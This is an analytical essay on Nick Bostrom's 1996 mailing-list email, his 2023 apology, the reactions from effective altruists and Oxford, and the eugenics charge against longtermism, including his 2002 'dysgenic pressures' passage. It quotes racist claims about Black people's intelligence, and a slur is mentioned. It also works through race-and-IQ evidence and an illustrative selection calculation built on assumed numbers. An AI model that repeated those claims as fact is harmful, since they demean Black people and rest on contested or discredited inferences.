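# Nick Bostrom's 1996 email, his 2023 apology and the eugenics charge against longtermism

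## What the email and the apology say

Nick Bostrom, born in 1973, is a Swedish philosopher who writes about humanity's distant future, human enhancement and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. In January 2023 he published a racist email that he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, as a 23-year-old graduate student in London, and apologized for it. Critics took the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism, a school of moral thought he helped to found, is a form of eugenics.

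Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its strong form holds that this is the key priority. Tom Ough's book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a history of FHI, traces the view to the philosopher Derek Parfit, the economist John Broome and Bostrom. Much of its practical program aims to reduce existential risk, meaning any risk that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reason to find the most effective ways of doing good.

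Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan far beyond present limits. Bostrom was a transhumanist before anyone used the word "longtermism", and his 1996 email went to the unmoderated mailing list of an early transhumanist group, the Extropians. According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the group grew up around a magazine whose first issue, in 1988, ran to 50 copies, and the mailing list followed in 1991.

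Eugenics is the attempt to improve the inherited traits of a population, historically often by coercion. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who became the movement's most persistent critic, writes in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* that California sterilized some 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979. Some bioethicists use the word much more broadly, to include parents' free choices about their own children's genes, and part of the later dispute depends on which meaning is used.

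### The thread of August 1996

The email came out of a discussion about manners. Members of the list had been arguing with outsiders on the website HotWired, and one member, David Musick, had written that people could keep their limitations if they wished, but "ultimately, they will cost you your existence". Another member, Douglas Houts, complained that lines like this would scare people off. On 20 August Max More (1996), president of the Extropy Institute, agreed with Houts in a post to the list and added that the accusation of being a cult had come up again on HotWired.

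Musick was unrepentant and explained, in a post about his "offensive post", that he had meant to offend (Musick, 1996). He planned to get people worked up and then talk them down with friendlier messages, a method he had picked up from his father. A day later, in *Offending People's Minds* (1996), he narrowed the claim. By offense he meant putting an idea bluntly, with "no sugar coating", rather than insult or ridicule. The aim was to get the other person to start thinking about the idea, whether or not they agreed with it.

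Bostrom's email, *Re: Offending People's Minds* (1996), is a reply to Musick. Bostrom wrote that, like Musick, he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking, and that the more "counterintuitive and repugnant" a formulation was, the more it appealed to him, provided it was logically correct. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and he added, "I like that sentence and think it is true."

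But he had come to believe that he would not have much success with most people if he spoke like that. They would think he was a racist who disliked black people and thought it fair to treat them badly, which he denied. He said he meant only that black people probably had "a lower average IQ than mankind in general", and that IQ was highly correlated with what people normally mean by "smart" and "stupid". He thought most people would instead hear an expression of hatred, which he illustrated with a sentence containing a racial slur. He concluded that provocative objectivity might please him and many others on the list, but could be "a less effective strategy" with everyone else. He still thought it laudable to accustom people to "the offensiveness of truth", but warned Musick to expect some personal damage.

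The email makes a factual claim about average IQ, which Bostrom hedged ("I may be wrong about the facts") and based only on "what I have read". The claim also shifts as he explains it, since the sentence he liked compares black people with whites and his explanation compares them with mankind in general. In the discussion under an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive* (2023), one commenter argued that the combination of this claim and his enjoyment of the wording is what makes the email so toxic, because it rules out the charitable reading that Bostrom believed something unpleasant and regretted it. Bostrom does advise against blunt speech, but only because it persuades few people and hurts the speaker, and his reasoning doesn't consider the people the sentence insults.

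Bostrom named no cause for the difference he alleged, and his email said nothing about genes, heredity or eugenics. In Truthdig, Torres describes the view that Black people are less intelligent "for genetic reasons" as exactly the one Bostrom expressed, but Bostrom did not express it. Claiming that average test scores differ is not the same as claiming that the difference is genetic, and psychologists were separating the two claims that same year. A long comment under the *Brief note* quotes the 1996 report of an American Psychological Association task force, which put the gap between Black and white Americans at about 15 points and found little direct support for cultural explanations and none for a genetic one. Bostrom may privately have favored a genetic explanation in 1996, but the email does not show whether he did.

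### The replies, and what Bostrom wrote next

The archive's time stamps are unreliable (Sarah Marr's reply is dated one day before the email it answers), but the order of the exchange is clear enough from who quotes whom.

Marr (1996) thought Bostrom's position incoherent because nobody can claim to speak with pure objectivity while choosing words for the repugnance they arouse. She argued that "stupid" is so emotive that it was naive to expect anyone to take the sentence as a neutral report. She also worried about damage to Extropianism. In a parallel reply to Musick, Marr argued against giving offense. People who can treat a blunt statement as an intellectual challenge would have listened to a polite one, she wrote, and the rest will react emotionally and stop listening.

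Her objections concern wording and its effects. Fred Moulton (1996) came closer to addressing the content. He wrote that presenting the sentence as an example of a "truth" was "at best confusing", and suggested that anyone looking for offensive truths should pick examples about themselves, with "more rigor and less ambiguity".

Bostrom defended himself over the following days. In an answer that Marr quoted on 25 August, he agreed that "stupid" was emotive but said the connotation might wear off if people used the word as though it were not. She replied that gay people had been able to reclaim "queer" because they applied it to themselves, and that outsiders could not do the same for "stupid". On 26 August, when another member suggested that he could choose a more exact word, Bostrom granted that a "dry technical vocabulary" existed. But he wrote that emotionally loaded words were replacing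 arguments in public debate, and that he would hate to pay tribute to that practice by "giving up the most expressive part of my language".

In another post that day, Bostrom returned to the sentence about race. In the lines Marr quoted, he suggested there was perhaps "more room for optimism" about it than about the word "stupid" alone, and that an educator might hope to get many people to see how it differed from the sentence expressing hatred. On 30 August, in a passage quoted by Eric Watt Forste (1996), he wrote that his reader had perhaps taken "Blacks are..." to mean "All blacks are...". Forste answered that this was precisely the point, since anyone who insists on speaking in ways he knows are easily misunderstood will get into trouble, and he doubted that the project was worth the trouble.

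These posts matter because Bostrom wrote in 2023 that he had "immediately apologized for writing it at the time, within 24 hours". A search of the archived thread turned up no such apology. Nor did anyone produce one in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion under *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* (2023), although participants argued at length about whether he was sincere. He may still have apologized, since he could have done so privately or under another subject line, and Marr and Forste quoted only the lines they were answering.

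The later posts limit what an apology could have covered. Bostrom might well have apologized for the slur, or for upsetting people, while still defending the rest. He is much less likely to have apologized for the sentence about black people's intelligence, since two days after the email he was hoping that people would learn to take that sentence calmly, and six days after it he was clarifying what it meant.

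### How the email came to light

The email then stayed in a public archive for 26 years. According to the account in Truthdig, Torres found it in 2022 while working on a series of articles about longtermism and eugenics, and wrote to everyone in the thread to ask whether it was genuine. One of them confirmed that it was. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, an FHI researcher and longtime collaborator of Bostrom's, who replied that it was probably authentic and then, apparently, told Bostrom.

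Bostrom decided to publish first. His apology is dated 9 January 2023, and Sandberg shared it on Twitter for him because Bostrom does not use the site. Ough dates the tweet to 9 January as well, but Habiba Banu's *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* puts the apology on the 9th and Sandberg's thread on the 11th. Banu's date is probably the better one, because her post separates the two events and Ough was writing about two years later.

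### The apology of January 2023

Bostrom began *Apology for an Old Email* by saying he had heard that someone was searching the archive for "embarrassing materials to disseminate about people". He thought it would probably have been best for everything on the list to be "buried and forgotten", but he feared that others would extract the most offensive parts, frame them maliciously and use them in "smear campaigns". To pre-empt this, he disclosed his own email, reprinting the 1996 passage with the slur spelled out.

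In his 2023 apology, Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and the use of the slur "repulsive", and he apologized "unreservedly". He wrote that he rejected the email utterly and that it did not accurately represent his views, "then or now".

He then set out his actual views, writing that provocative styles of communication have a place, "but not like this!" He thought it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care leads to unequal social outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He said much of his charitable giving had gone to fighting this problem, with many thousands of pounds going to organizations including GiveDirectly, the Black Health Alliance, the Iodine Global Network and the SCI Foundation.

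Bostrom declined to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive abilities. He wrote that this was not his area of expertise and that he had no particular interest in the question. He would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors play any role "in addition to environmental factors". He thus took an environmental contribution for granted and left open whether genetic or epigenetic factors also contribute. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported that he attributed the differences to unequal access to education, nutrients and health care, which is a firmer claim than the one he made.

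The apology's last topic was eugenics, which the email never mentions. In a note to the Truthdig article, Torres attributes its inclusion to the series on longtermism and eugenics then in preparation. If that is right, Bostrom was replying to an accusation that had not yet appeared in print. He wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood." He recalled the atrocities committed in its name and pointed out that academic bioethicists sometimes use the word in a far broader sense, which includes the view that couples undergoing IVF should have access to genetic screening. He supported some uses of such practices and opposed others. He broadly favored wide parental choice, including some choices that would count as enhancement rather than therapy, and listed several of his own publications on the subject.

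Set against the claims of 1996, the apology is specific about some things and silent about others.

| What Bostrom wrote in 1996 | What he wrote about it in 2023 |
|---|---|
| The slur, in a sentence meant to show what most people would hear | "Repulsive"; he apologizes for it expressly |
| He likes blunt and repugnant formulations of what he takes to be true | Provocation has a place, but not in this form; he does not explain the liking |
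| The sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" is true | Nothing about this sentence in particular |
| Black people probably have a lower average IQ | Nothing direct; unequal conditions sometimes lead to disparities in cognitive capacity |
| IQ is highly correlated with being "smart" | Nothing |
| He does not dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly | Not restated; he condemns unequal access and lists his donations |

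The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* reported the main gap in the apology, which is that Bostrom "does not explicitly apologize for the substance of the comments about relative IQ".

Bostrom's rejection of the whole email does not make clear which of its claims he now denies. He presumably stands by some of it, such as his statement that he does not dislike black people and his advice that talking like this is a bad way to persuade anyone. The apology gives very little indication of whether he still believes the claim about average IQ. He may have dropped it, or he may still think it probable, regret how he put it, and believe that poverty and poor health care explain the difference.

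Bostrom may have meant by "then or now" that the email made him sound hateful when he was not, which fits what he wrote in 1996. If he meant that he did not believe the claim about IQ even then, his posts from that August suggest that he did. He kept explaining the sentence for days, and he did not take it back in any of the lines that survive from those posts.

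## How critics, defenders and Oxford judged it

Few people who wrote about the email in January 2023 defended its language. Most of the debate was about the apology, particularly whether Bostrom should have taken back what he had written about intelligence.

### Objections to the apology

In Truthdig, Torres wrote that someone who apologizes well shows that they understand why their actions were wrong and are sincerely sorry, and takes concrete steps toward making things right. Torres thought Bostrom did none of these things.

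Torres has a good case that Bostrom didn't show understanding, since he never explained what was wrong with the claim about black people or whom it might hurt. Whether he was sorry is harder to judge from a document. Torres pointed to the apology's opening about smear campaigns and to a new line on Bostrom's website about distractions that buzz around us "like a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitos". Torres took the mosquitos to be Bostrom's critics. That may be right, but the line names nobody and Torres offers the reading as a guess. Bostrom announced nothing new to make things right, and the donations he listed were all in the past.

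The donations don't help much with the charge of racism either. Under a statement by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the EA movement, one commenter asked how a movement that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the less fortunate, mostly in Africa, could have a racism problem. Another answered that people can send aid to Africa and still believe that black people are stupider than white people. The Editorial Board's *Nick Bostrom's perfect congruence with bigotry* (2023) similarly argued from Bostrom's own case that racism and philanthropy can "happily coexist". His giving is consistent with his 1996 statement that he did not dislike black people, but it doesn't show what he thinks about average IQ.

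Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and a prominent critic of longtermism, thought the apology and Anders Sandberg's Twitter thread defending it were worse than the email, because Bostrom and Sandberg had written them "in preparation for publicity". Sandberg had said that the email did not match the views and behavior he had seen in 25 years of knowing Bostrom, and that it had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". Several people who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been just as shocking then. Marr and Moulton objected within days in the 1996 thread, which partly supports this, though Marr objected mainly to the wording.

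Critics also objected to Bostrom's refusal to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups. One reader, commenting under *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, took it as a "dog-whistle", a phrase that sounds neutral to most people and friendly to racists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked closely with Bostrom at FHI and was now acting director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was also disappointed and wanted "a clear and unequivocal disavowal of 'race science'". An anonymous forum post, *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* (2023), later quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh's words against Bostrom.

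### The evidence on genetic explanations

Average scores on IQ tests differ between groups. Hardly anyone in these arguments denied this, but people disagreed about the cause. Habiba Banu wrote in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* that environmental differences explain gaps in attainment much better, and listed the geneticist Adam Rutherford among her sources.

The case for an environmental explanation starts from how far circumstances can move scores. A commenter under the Centre for Effective Altruism's statement summarized an article by intelligence researchers on this. Average scores rose by 18 points in 50 years, which is an instance of the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Genes do not change nearly that fast. In one study, adoption from a poor family into a rich one raised children's scores by 12 to 18 points.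 The gap between Black and white Americans, meanwhile, had narrowed by 5 points in 30 years, to about 9.5. If a change of circumstances can shift scores by more than the whole remaining gap, the gap doesn't need a genetic explanation. (This falls short of proving that genes contribute nothing.)

Heritability estimates can't show that genes cause an average difference between populations. They measure how much of the variation within one population is associated with genetic differences, under that population's living conditions. Heritability could be high in each of two populations even if they differ on average only because one is poorer.

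On the other side, commenters cited a survey in which 84% of intelligence researchers attributed the gap at least partly to genes. Another commenter, Muireall, checked the published results and found that only 265 of the 1,345 people invited had responded. Only 86 answered the question about Black and white Americans, and on average they attributed 47% of the difference to genes. On similar questions about differences between countries, the average was 20%. Respondents who rated media coverage of intelligence research gave the highest marks for accuracy to the blog of Steve Sailer, a writer known for promoting genetic explanations of racial differences. Muireall concluded that a group with strong and unusual views was probably overrepresented among the respondents. That seems likely, and the survey was also of intelligence researchers rather than geneticists.

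So Bostrom could have said, without claiming certainty, that the evidence for a genetic cause is poor and the evidence for environmental causes is good. Instead, he said he lacked the expertise. That is a little surprising, since he had published on selecting embryos for intelligence, although predicting differences between siblings is a different problem from explaining differences between populations.

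### The split inside effective altruism

CEA, which shared an office building with FHI, condemned Bostrom's words on 12 January. Its statement, which Hashim (2023) posted as *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*, affirmed "the core belief that all people count equally" and called his words "recklessly flawed and reprehensible".

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a discussion forum with close ties to the movement, objected the next morning. He complained that CEA was claiming to speak for people it had not consulted, had linked to neither document, and had left it unclear whether it was condemning the email or the apology. He thought the apology's claims were "quite reasonable".

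Habryka also denied that effective altruists have any core belief in equality. In his view, people count roughly equally because their minds are very similar. If human populations differed a great deal in the relevant ways, he thought the movement would face "a real moral dilemma", but he expected any such differences to be small and not to match racist stereotypes. Amber Dawn replied that counting equally means one person's wellbeing is no more important than another's, and that a health economist who gives priority to a young patient does so only because the young have more wellbeing to lose. Readers gave the two comments similar scores, with 187 points for Dawn's and 177 for Habryka's.

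This exchange bears on eugenics more directly than most of what people wrote that week. Under Dawn's principle, no discovery about intelligence could make one group's wellbeing matter less. Habryka said his own position does not rule that out, though his main examples were about how much happiness or suffering a being can feel, not IQ.

On 20 January Hashim apologized for the statement. He had drafted it as a short quote for journalists and now thought posting it on the forum had been a mistake. He said it was a reaction to the 1996 email and was not meant to suggest that Bostrom thinks people count unequally. The condemnation therefore does not show what CEA thought of Bostrom's apology.

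Banu thought the apology was "cowardly" because Bostrom kept stressing the email's age, the low tone of the list and his fear of being smeared. She did not want to put the subject off limits, and she accepted that people will sometimes say wrong things online. But she thought anyone who raises race and intelligence should show that they know how people have used such ideas. Her examples included about 60,000 sterilizations under American eugenics programs and the Nuremberg defendants who submitted a book by the American eugenicist Madison Grant in their defense.

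One commenter replied that nobody expects a discussion of French people to begin with a historical introduction. The comparison misses Banu's point that governments had sterilized people based on claims very similar to the one in Bostrom's email.

### What his defenders were defending

Some people defended the email's claim. A commenter on Cinera's *I Support Bostrom* (2023) wrote that "all available evidence" suggests that black people are on average less intelligent, and that Bostrom had stated observed facts insensitively. The commenter admitted that the causes were "considerably murkier". But the observed difference is in test scores, and treating it as a difference in intelligence requires a further argument about what the tests measure.

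Habryka and others defended the apology. A popular comment at the time was that the email was horrible but the apology seemed reasonable. Critics had called the passage on eugenics an irrelevant digression, but some defenders argued that a bioethicist needs to say which sense of the word he means.

Cinera, a Nigerian rationalist who had moved to the UK and was training to work on AI safety, offered a narrower defense and declined to discuss race and IQ at all. Cinera admired Bostrom for not professing "more socially palatable views" than the ones he held. Cinera granted that Bostrom could have written a better apology, but said that doing so might have required him to be dishonest about his beliefs.

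Other commenters suggested honest ways to improve the apology, such as dropping the opening about smear campaigns and acknowledging the harm these ideas have done. Cinera's argument also works only if Bostrom was candid. He was if he really had no opinion about genes, but if he privately favored a genetic explanation, writing that he had no "particular interest in the question" was evasive and his admirers were wrong to praise his candor.

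Another Black commenter rejected the appeal to honesty, arguing that nobody would praise a Holocaust denier's integrity and that the claim about black people's intelligence is just as discredited and also harmful. Cinera replied that the claim may well be false but that the evidence for it is not as tenuous as the evidence for Holocaust denial, and agreed that no single person speaks for all Black effective altruists. Cinera changed the post's title after a complaint that it encouraged people to take sides, and the forum's index of posts about *Nick Bostrom* lists it as *My Thoughts on Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*.

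Defenders also asked what harm the email had done beyond upsetting people. Two Oxford students gave an answer in *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black student of classics and philosophy, said it terrified her that someone who might have taught her would casually suggest that her race made her less intelligent. Joyce Ekakoro, who was studying philosophy, politics and economics, said the email had "tainted" her time at Oxford. They objected to depending on teachers who might think less of them, and an apology that did not retract the claim about IQ could do little to reassure them.

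### The call for him to step down

The anonymous post calling for Bostrom to resign as director appeared on 4 March 2023. Its author wanted him to remain a professor and keep doing research at FHI. Much of the case concerned his management rather than race. The author said that Bostrom micromanaged, had gone through between five and ten administrators in a decade, and had neglected relations with the university. The author took the apology as further proof of bad judgment, since Bostrom had apparently not shown it to anyone who could have warned him.

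The post also listed the damage so far. Jonas Sandbrink, the last full-time researcher in FHI's biosecurity group, had resigned, citing the director's "careless attitude" to social justice and "basic human decency". Dustin Moskovitz, a main funder of FHI's largest donor, had tweeted that dangerous claims require nearly unassailable evidence. The author also counted CEA's statement as a reaction to the apology, although Hashim had explained in January that it was about the email.

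Habryka replied that FHI was valuable because it was willing to follow ideas anywhere, that Bostrom was the main reason for this, and that closing the institute would be better than handing it to someone else. A former employee who had worked there for two years disagreed and thought a change of director was overdue. Ó hÉigeartaigh took no side on whether Bostrom should resign and suggested appointing a co-director. He was still unhappy with the apology, but he wrote that he had never seen or heard racist views at FHI and would have left if he had. His testimony carries some weight because he criticized Bostrom in the same comment, though it covers only 2011 to 2015.

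### The Oxford inquiry

Oxford condemned the email while it was still investigating. In January 2023 a spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the university and the Faculty of Philosophy were looking into the matter and condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed. On 13 January the faculty said in its own statement, which Cherwell reproduced, that it does not moderate its members' opinions but has no room for hate speech. Referring to the email and the "recent apology", it rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language". Unlike CEA, the faculty seems to have objected to something in the apology too, though it did not say what.

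The university then suspended Bostrom. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), it also barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any FHI work during the suspension. His staff asked the university what was going on, and people there told Ough that it refused to discuss the matter with anyone but the suspended director.

Oxford told Bostrom the outcome on 10 August 2023, and he went back to work. The university does not appear to have published its decision. The known text is an excerpt, with an ellipsis in the middle, that Bostrom added to the end of his apology. In it the university says that it does not consider him "to be a racist" or to "hold racist views", and that it considers his apology sincere.

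The excerpt also credits Bostrom with an "acknowledgement of the distress your actions caused". His published apology contains no such acknowledgement, so he presumably made it to the investigators. If so, he partly met Torres's demand for understanding, but the people he had offended could not hear it.

The finding is evidence in Bostrom's favor because the investigators had seven months, could question him, and worked for a university that had already condemned him in public. But they were judging his present views and his sincerity, and a sincere apology can still be a poor one. It is also unclear what they meant by "racist". In 1996 Bostrom took the word to require ill will toward black people, while several of his critics in 2023 applied it to anyone who believes that some races are less intelligent than others. He could be racist by the second definition but not the first, and the published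 lines do not show which one Oxford used or whether anyone asked him about average IQ. They also do not mention his 2002 paper or longtermism.

### Whether the email closed FHI

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, eight months after clearing its director. Some writers suspected a connection. Weekly Worker's *Death in academia*, for example, raised the possibility that the "headwinds" FHI blamed for its closure were political, and mentioned the email.

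The dates are evidence against the email being the original cause of FHI's closure. Ough reports that in late 2020, more than two years before the apology, the university stopped FHI from hiring and froze its fundraising. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticizing Bostrom's management. By June 2022 the staff had shrunk to its 2017 size. The March 2023 post described the same hiring freeze a year before the closure, so it was not written to explain the closure.

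Bostrom told Ough that Oxford's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and that the university had said no when he asked whether the email played any part. Oxford has neither confirmed nor contradicted his account. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it repeated an earlier general statement that it regularly reviews its research structures and had decided to close this one. The faculty's chair declined to comment. Ough therefore relies largely on FHI's own people, who had reason to blame bureaucracy rather than their director's conduct. Some of them did fault the institute, though. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

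The email probably still did some harm. FHI lost at least one researcher and some of its reputation over it, and the suspension left the institute without its director for months while senior staff were looking for a way to save it, including a move to the physics faculty. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had been at FHI almost from the start, said at its farewell gathering that its closure had been "over-determined", meaning that it would have happened even without any one of its causes. Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that he had had his "fill of academia", and he now works at a nonprofit he founded.

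## What the 2002 paper says about dysgenic pressures

Bostrom wrote nothing about heredity in the email, so critics who connect him with eugenics rely more on a paper he published six years later. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveys ways humanity might lose its future, including one under the heading "'Dysgenic' pressures". Dysgenic is the opposite of eugenic, and people use the word for a supposed decline in inherited traits that they think desirable. Bostrom gave the subject four paragraphs, fewer than 200 words in all, and ended by setting it aside.

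### Where the passage stands in the paper

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, with names partly borrowed from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

| Class | What happens | The risk he ranked first | How probable he thought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Much more probable than a crunch |
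| Crunch | Humanity survives but never develops into "posthumanity" | Resource depletion or ecological destruction | Much less probable than a bang |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realizes very little of what is possible and desirable | An uploaded human mind takes over | "Substantial probability" |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value | Evolution erodes our potential or our core values | "Significant probability" for two scenarios |

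Bostrom used "posthumanity" to mean a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. A crunch therefore need not involve suffering. If people permanently lost the chance to become posthuman, that would be an existential disaster on this definition, even if they lived contentedly for a million years. One of Bostrom's examples was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

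Bostrom listed five crunches in rough order of probability. Dysgenic pressures come third, after resource depletion and a world government (or some other stable social order) that stops progress. The fourth is that posthuman technology turns out to be too difficult, and the fifth is a catch-all for anything unforeseen. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but he attributed very little of that to crunches. He wrote that they should not "play a dominant role in our thinking at this point", but would need a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

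### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom thought it possible that an advanced civilization depends on having "a sufficiently large fraction of intellectually talented individuals". He then wrote, without giving a source, that there seemed to be a negative correlation "in some places" between intellectual achievement and fertility. If this went on long enough, he wrote, humans might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species", which he named *homo philoprogenitus*, lover of many offspring.

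The argument is missing a step. Selection changes a population's genes only if it acts on genetic differences, and people's intellectual achievements also depend on other things, such as schooling. If many years at university lead people to start families later and have fewer children, achievement and fertility will be negatively correlated even among people with identical genes. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, whom Torres quotes in Truthdig for a similar view, explicitly assumes that people with higher degrees have "on average higher genetic intelligence levels". Bostrom needed this assumption too, but he neither stated nor defended it.

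Bostrom gave three reasons not to worry. First, IQ scores had been rising (the Flynn effect), the opposite of what the fertility pattern might suggest, although he noted that it was unsettled whether the rise reflected real gains in important intellectual functions. Second, he wrote that genetic engineering would soon let parents give their children genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and longevity. Third, natural evolution seemed to him much too slow in any case to have a significant effect before other developments had "made the issue moot".

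Bostrom's argument depends mainly on evolution being slow. The Flynn effect is a weak reply, because better schooling and nutrition could raise scores enough to hide a slight genetic decline. His "in any case" also suggests that he thought evolution's slowness was reason enough even without the Flynn effect or genetic engineering. But it is a reason only if some faster change comes first, so he was relying on a forecast about technology. The works he cited here were a transhumanist FAQ, which he had mostly written himself, and a book on medical nanotechnology.

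### The rival readings

Torres quotes only the sentence about the correlation and the one about the less brainy species. Readers of the Truthdig article don't learn that Bostrom mentioned the Flynn effect or thought evolution too slow to matter, so they would naturally take him to be warning of a current danger. Vice gave a fuller account, including his caveats that the trend might not hold and that genetic engineering might intervene, but it left out his point about evolution's speed, which was his main reason for setting the matter aside.

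Torres has a better argument from the history of the word "dysgenic". In the twentieth century, worries about dysgenic trends motivated immigration restrictions, bans on interracial marriage and forced sterilization. Bostrom used the word as a heading without mentioning any of this. He put it in quotation marks, perhaps to distance himself from it, but didn't explain why.

Bostrom's policy recommendations, at the end of the paper, range from research and international agreements to tracking asteroids and preparing for pandemics. None of them are about who should have children. He also wanted to pursue "intelligence augmentation" vigorously because making people smarter could reduce a wide range of risks, and he didn't present it as compensation for a genetic decline.

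Torres finds a racial meaning in "in some places", because white people tended to have fewer children than other groups at the time, in the United States and worldwide. The wording doesn't favor this reading. The phrase limits Bostrom's claim to a correlation that seemed to hold within some places, such as graduates in a country having fewer children than their neighbors. He wasn't comparing birth rates between places. Torres can fairly point to the 1996 email, since someone who had believed that black people had a lower average IQ could easily have had race in mind when he wrote about intelligence and fertility. That suspicion is reasonable, but nothing in the passage confirms it.

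Some defenders reply that a survey of existential risks ought to include unlikely ones, and that Bostrom dismissed this one anyway. He did dismiss it, but he left supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and loss of biodiversity off his list of bangs because they seemed too unlikely to cause a disaster on that scale. So he presumably thought dysgenic pressures deserved their place, and he ranked them above the possibility that posthuman technology is too hard to build. That ranking is hard to reconcile with his view that evolution would be too slow to have any significant effect. Perhaps he didn't think hard about the order. He wrote that he meant his ranking of the bangs as a basis for discussion.

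A critic can accept all of this and still object to how Bostrom dismissed the risk. He thought it would take too long, but he never rejected the premise that a civilization could decline because its more talented members had too few children. By his own reasoning, the worry would return if technology stalled. That reading seems right to me, but it's a smaller charge than the one Torres makes, because eugenicists wanted governments to act on that premise and Bostrom proposed nothing of the kind.

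### Evolution elsewhere in the paper

Bostrom took a different evolutionary danger much more seriously, and neither Torres nor Vice mentions it. In an appendix, he described how a posthuman civilization might end in a "whimper". Uploaded minds and machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly, so evolution among them could be fast. "Hobbyists", his name for those that spend some resources on unproductive activities, would lose out to the rest. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be "directed evolution", in which society shapes the selection pressures to favor the hobbyists, for example by taxing everyone else. This would need a single decision-making agent at the highest level, since societies that didn't subsidize their hobbyists would eventually outcompete those that did.

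Someone looking for eugenic ideas in the paper would find more here than in the passage on dysgenic pressures, because Bostrom was considering deliberate control over which types flourish. But his aim was nearly the reverse of the old eugenicists', since he wanted to protect the less productive from the more productive.

### How fast selection could work

The 2002 paper gives no figures for the speed of evolution. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a chapter on human enhancement, gives one. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or about 276,000 years at 30 years per generation.

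This is the wrong comparison for intelligence, however. It is the time a rare new variant needs to spread, whereas intelligence depends on a great many variants that are already common, and small shifts in all of them can move an average much sooner. Breeders have a simple formula for such cases:

*change per generation = heritability × selection differential*

The selection differential is the gap between a whole generation's average on a trait and the average for its members who have children, counting each parent once per child. For IQ, it equals the correlation between IQ and number of children, times the standard deviation of IQ, times the standard deviation of the number of children divided by the mean number of children.

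Suppose that the correlation between IQ and number of children is −0.1, that IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and that people have two children on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The selection differential is then −0.1 × 15 × 0.75, or about −1.1 points. With a heritability of 0.5 and generations of 30 years, average IQ would fall by about 0.56 points per generation, or 1.9 points per century. These inputs are illustrative round numbers, not measurements. The formula also assumes that inherited differences in IQ are as strongly linked to family size as other differences in IQ. If the link exists only because long schooling delays parenthood, there is no genetic decline.

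At the Flynn effect's rate of 18 IQ points in 50 years, about five years of gains would offset a century of the assumed decline.

Bostrom's premise was about the share of very talented people, which changes faster than the average score. If scores follow a bell curve, a 1.9-point drop in the average would cut the proportion of people above 130 from 2.3% to 1.7%. The average would still take eight centuries to fall by 15 points, or a little under three if the correlation were −0.3.

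On these assumptions, selection could matter within centuries, much sooner than "much too grand" suggests. Bostrom's dismissal still holds if conditions change in the first century or two, and he expected radical technology to change them. Readers who don't expect that can still agree with him, because the same fertility pattern would have to last for centuries. Researchers have not agreed on the direction of that pattern. An American paper that Bostrom later cited, and that Torres quotes in Truthdig, mentions earlier publications that found a neutral or slightly "eugenic" relationship between intelligence and fertility, though it calls them biased.

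Scores have also stopped rising in some places, which could be mistaken for a dysgenic decline that earlier gains had hidden. Torres quotes a 2019 tweet in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said that IQs seemed to be dropping in Norway. But Yudkowsky added that the effect "appears within families", and so was not due to immigration or dysgenic reproduction. If he had the data right, the inference is sound, because full siblings have the same parents. A change in which people have children can't explain why later-born siblings score lower than earlier-born ones. Birth order might explain it, and would need to be ruled out.

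These figures concern change over time in the average of a single population, not differences between racial groups. Even a real genetic decline in that average wouldn't explain why two groups within the population had different scores.

### The idea in Bostrom's later work

Torres wrote in Truthdig that Bostrom repeated his claim in a 2017 book chapter with Anders Sandberg. The two wrote that "IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies" and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. But the chapter first came out in 2009 with the same sentence in a footnote, so the remark is eight years older than Torres suggests.

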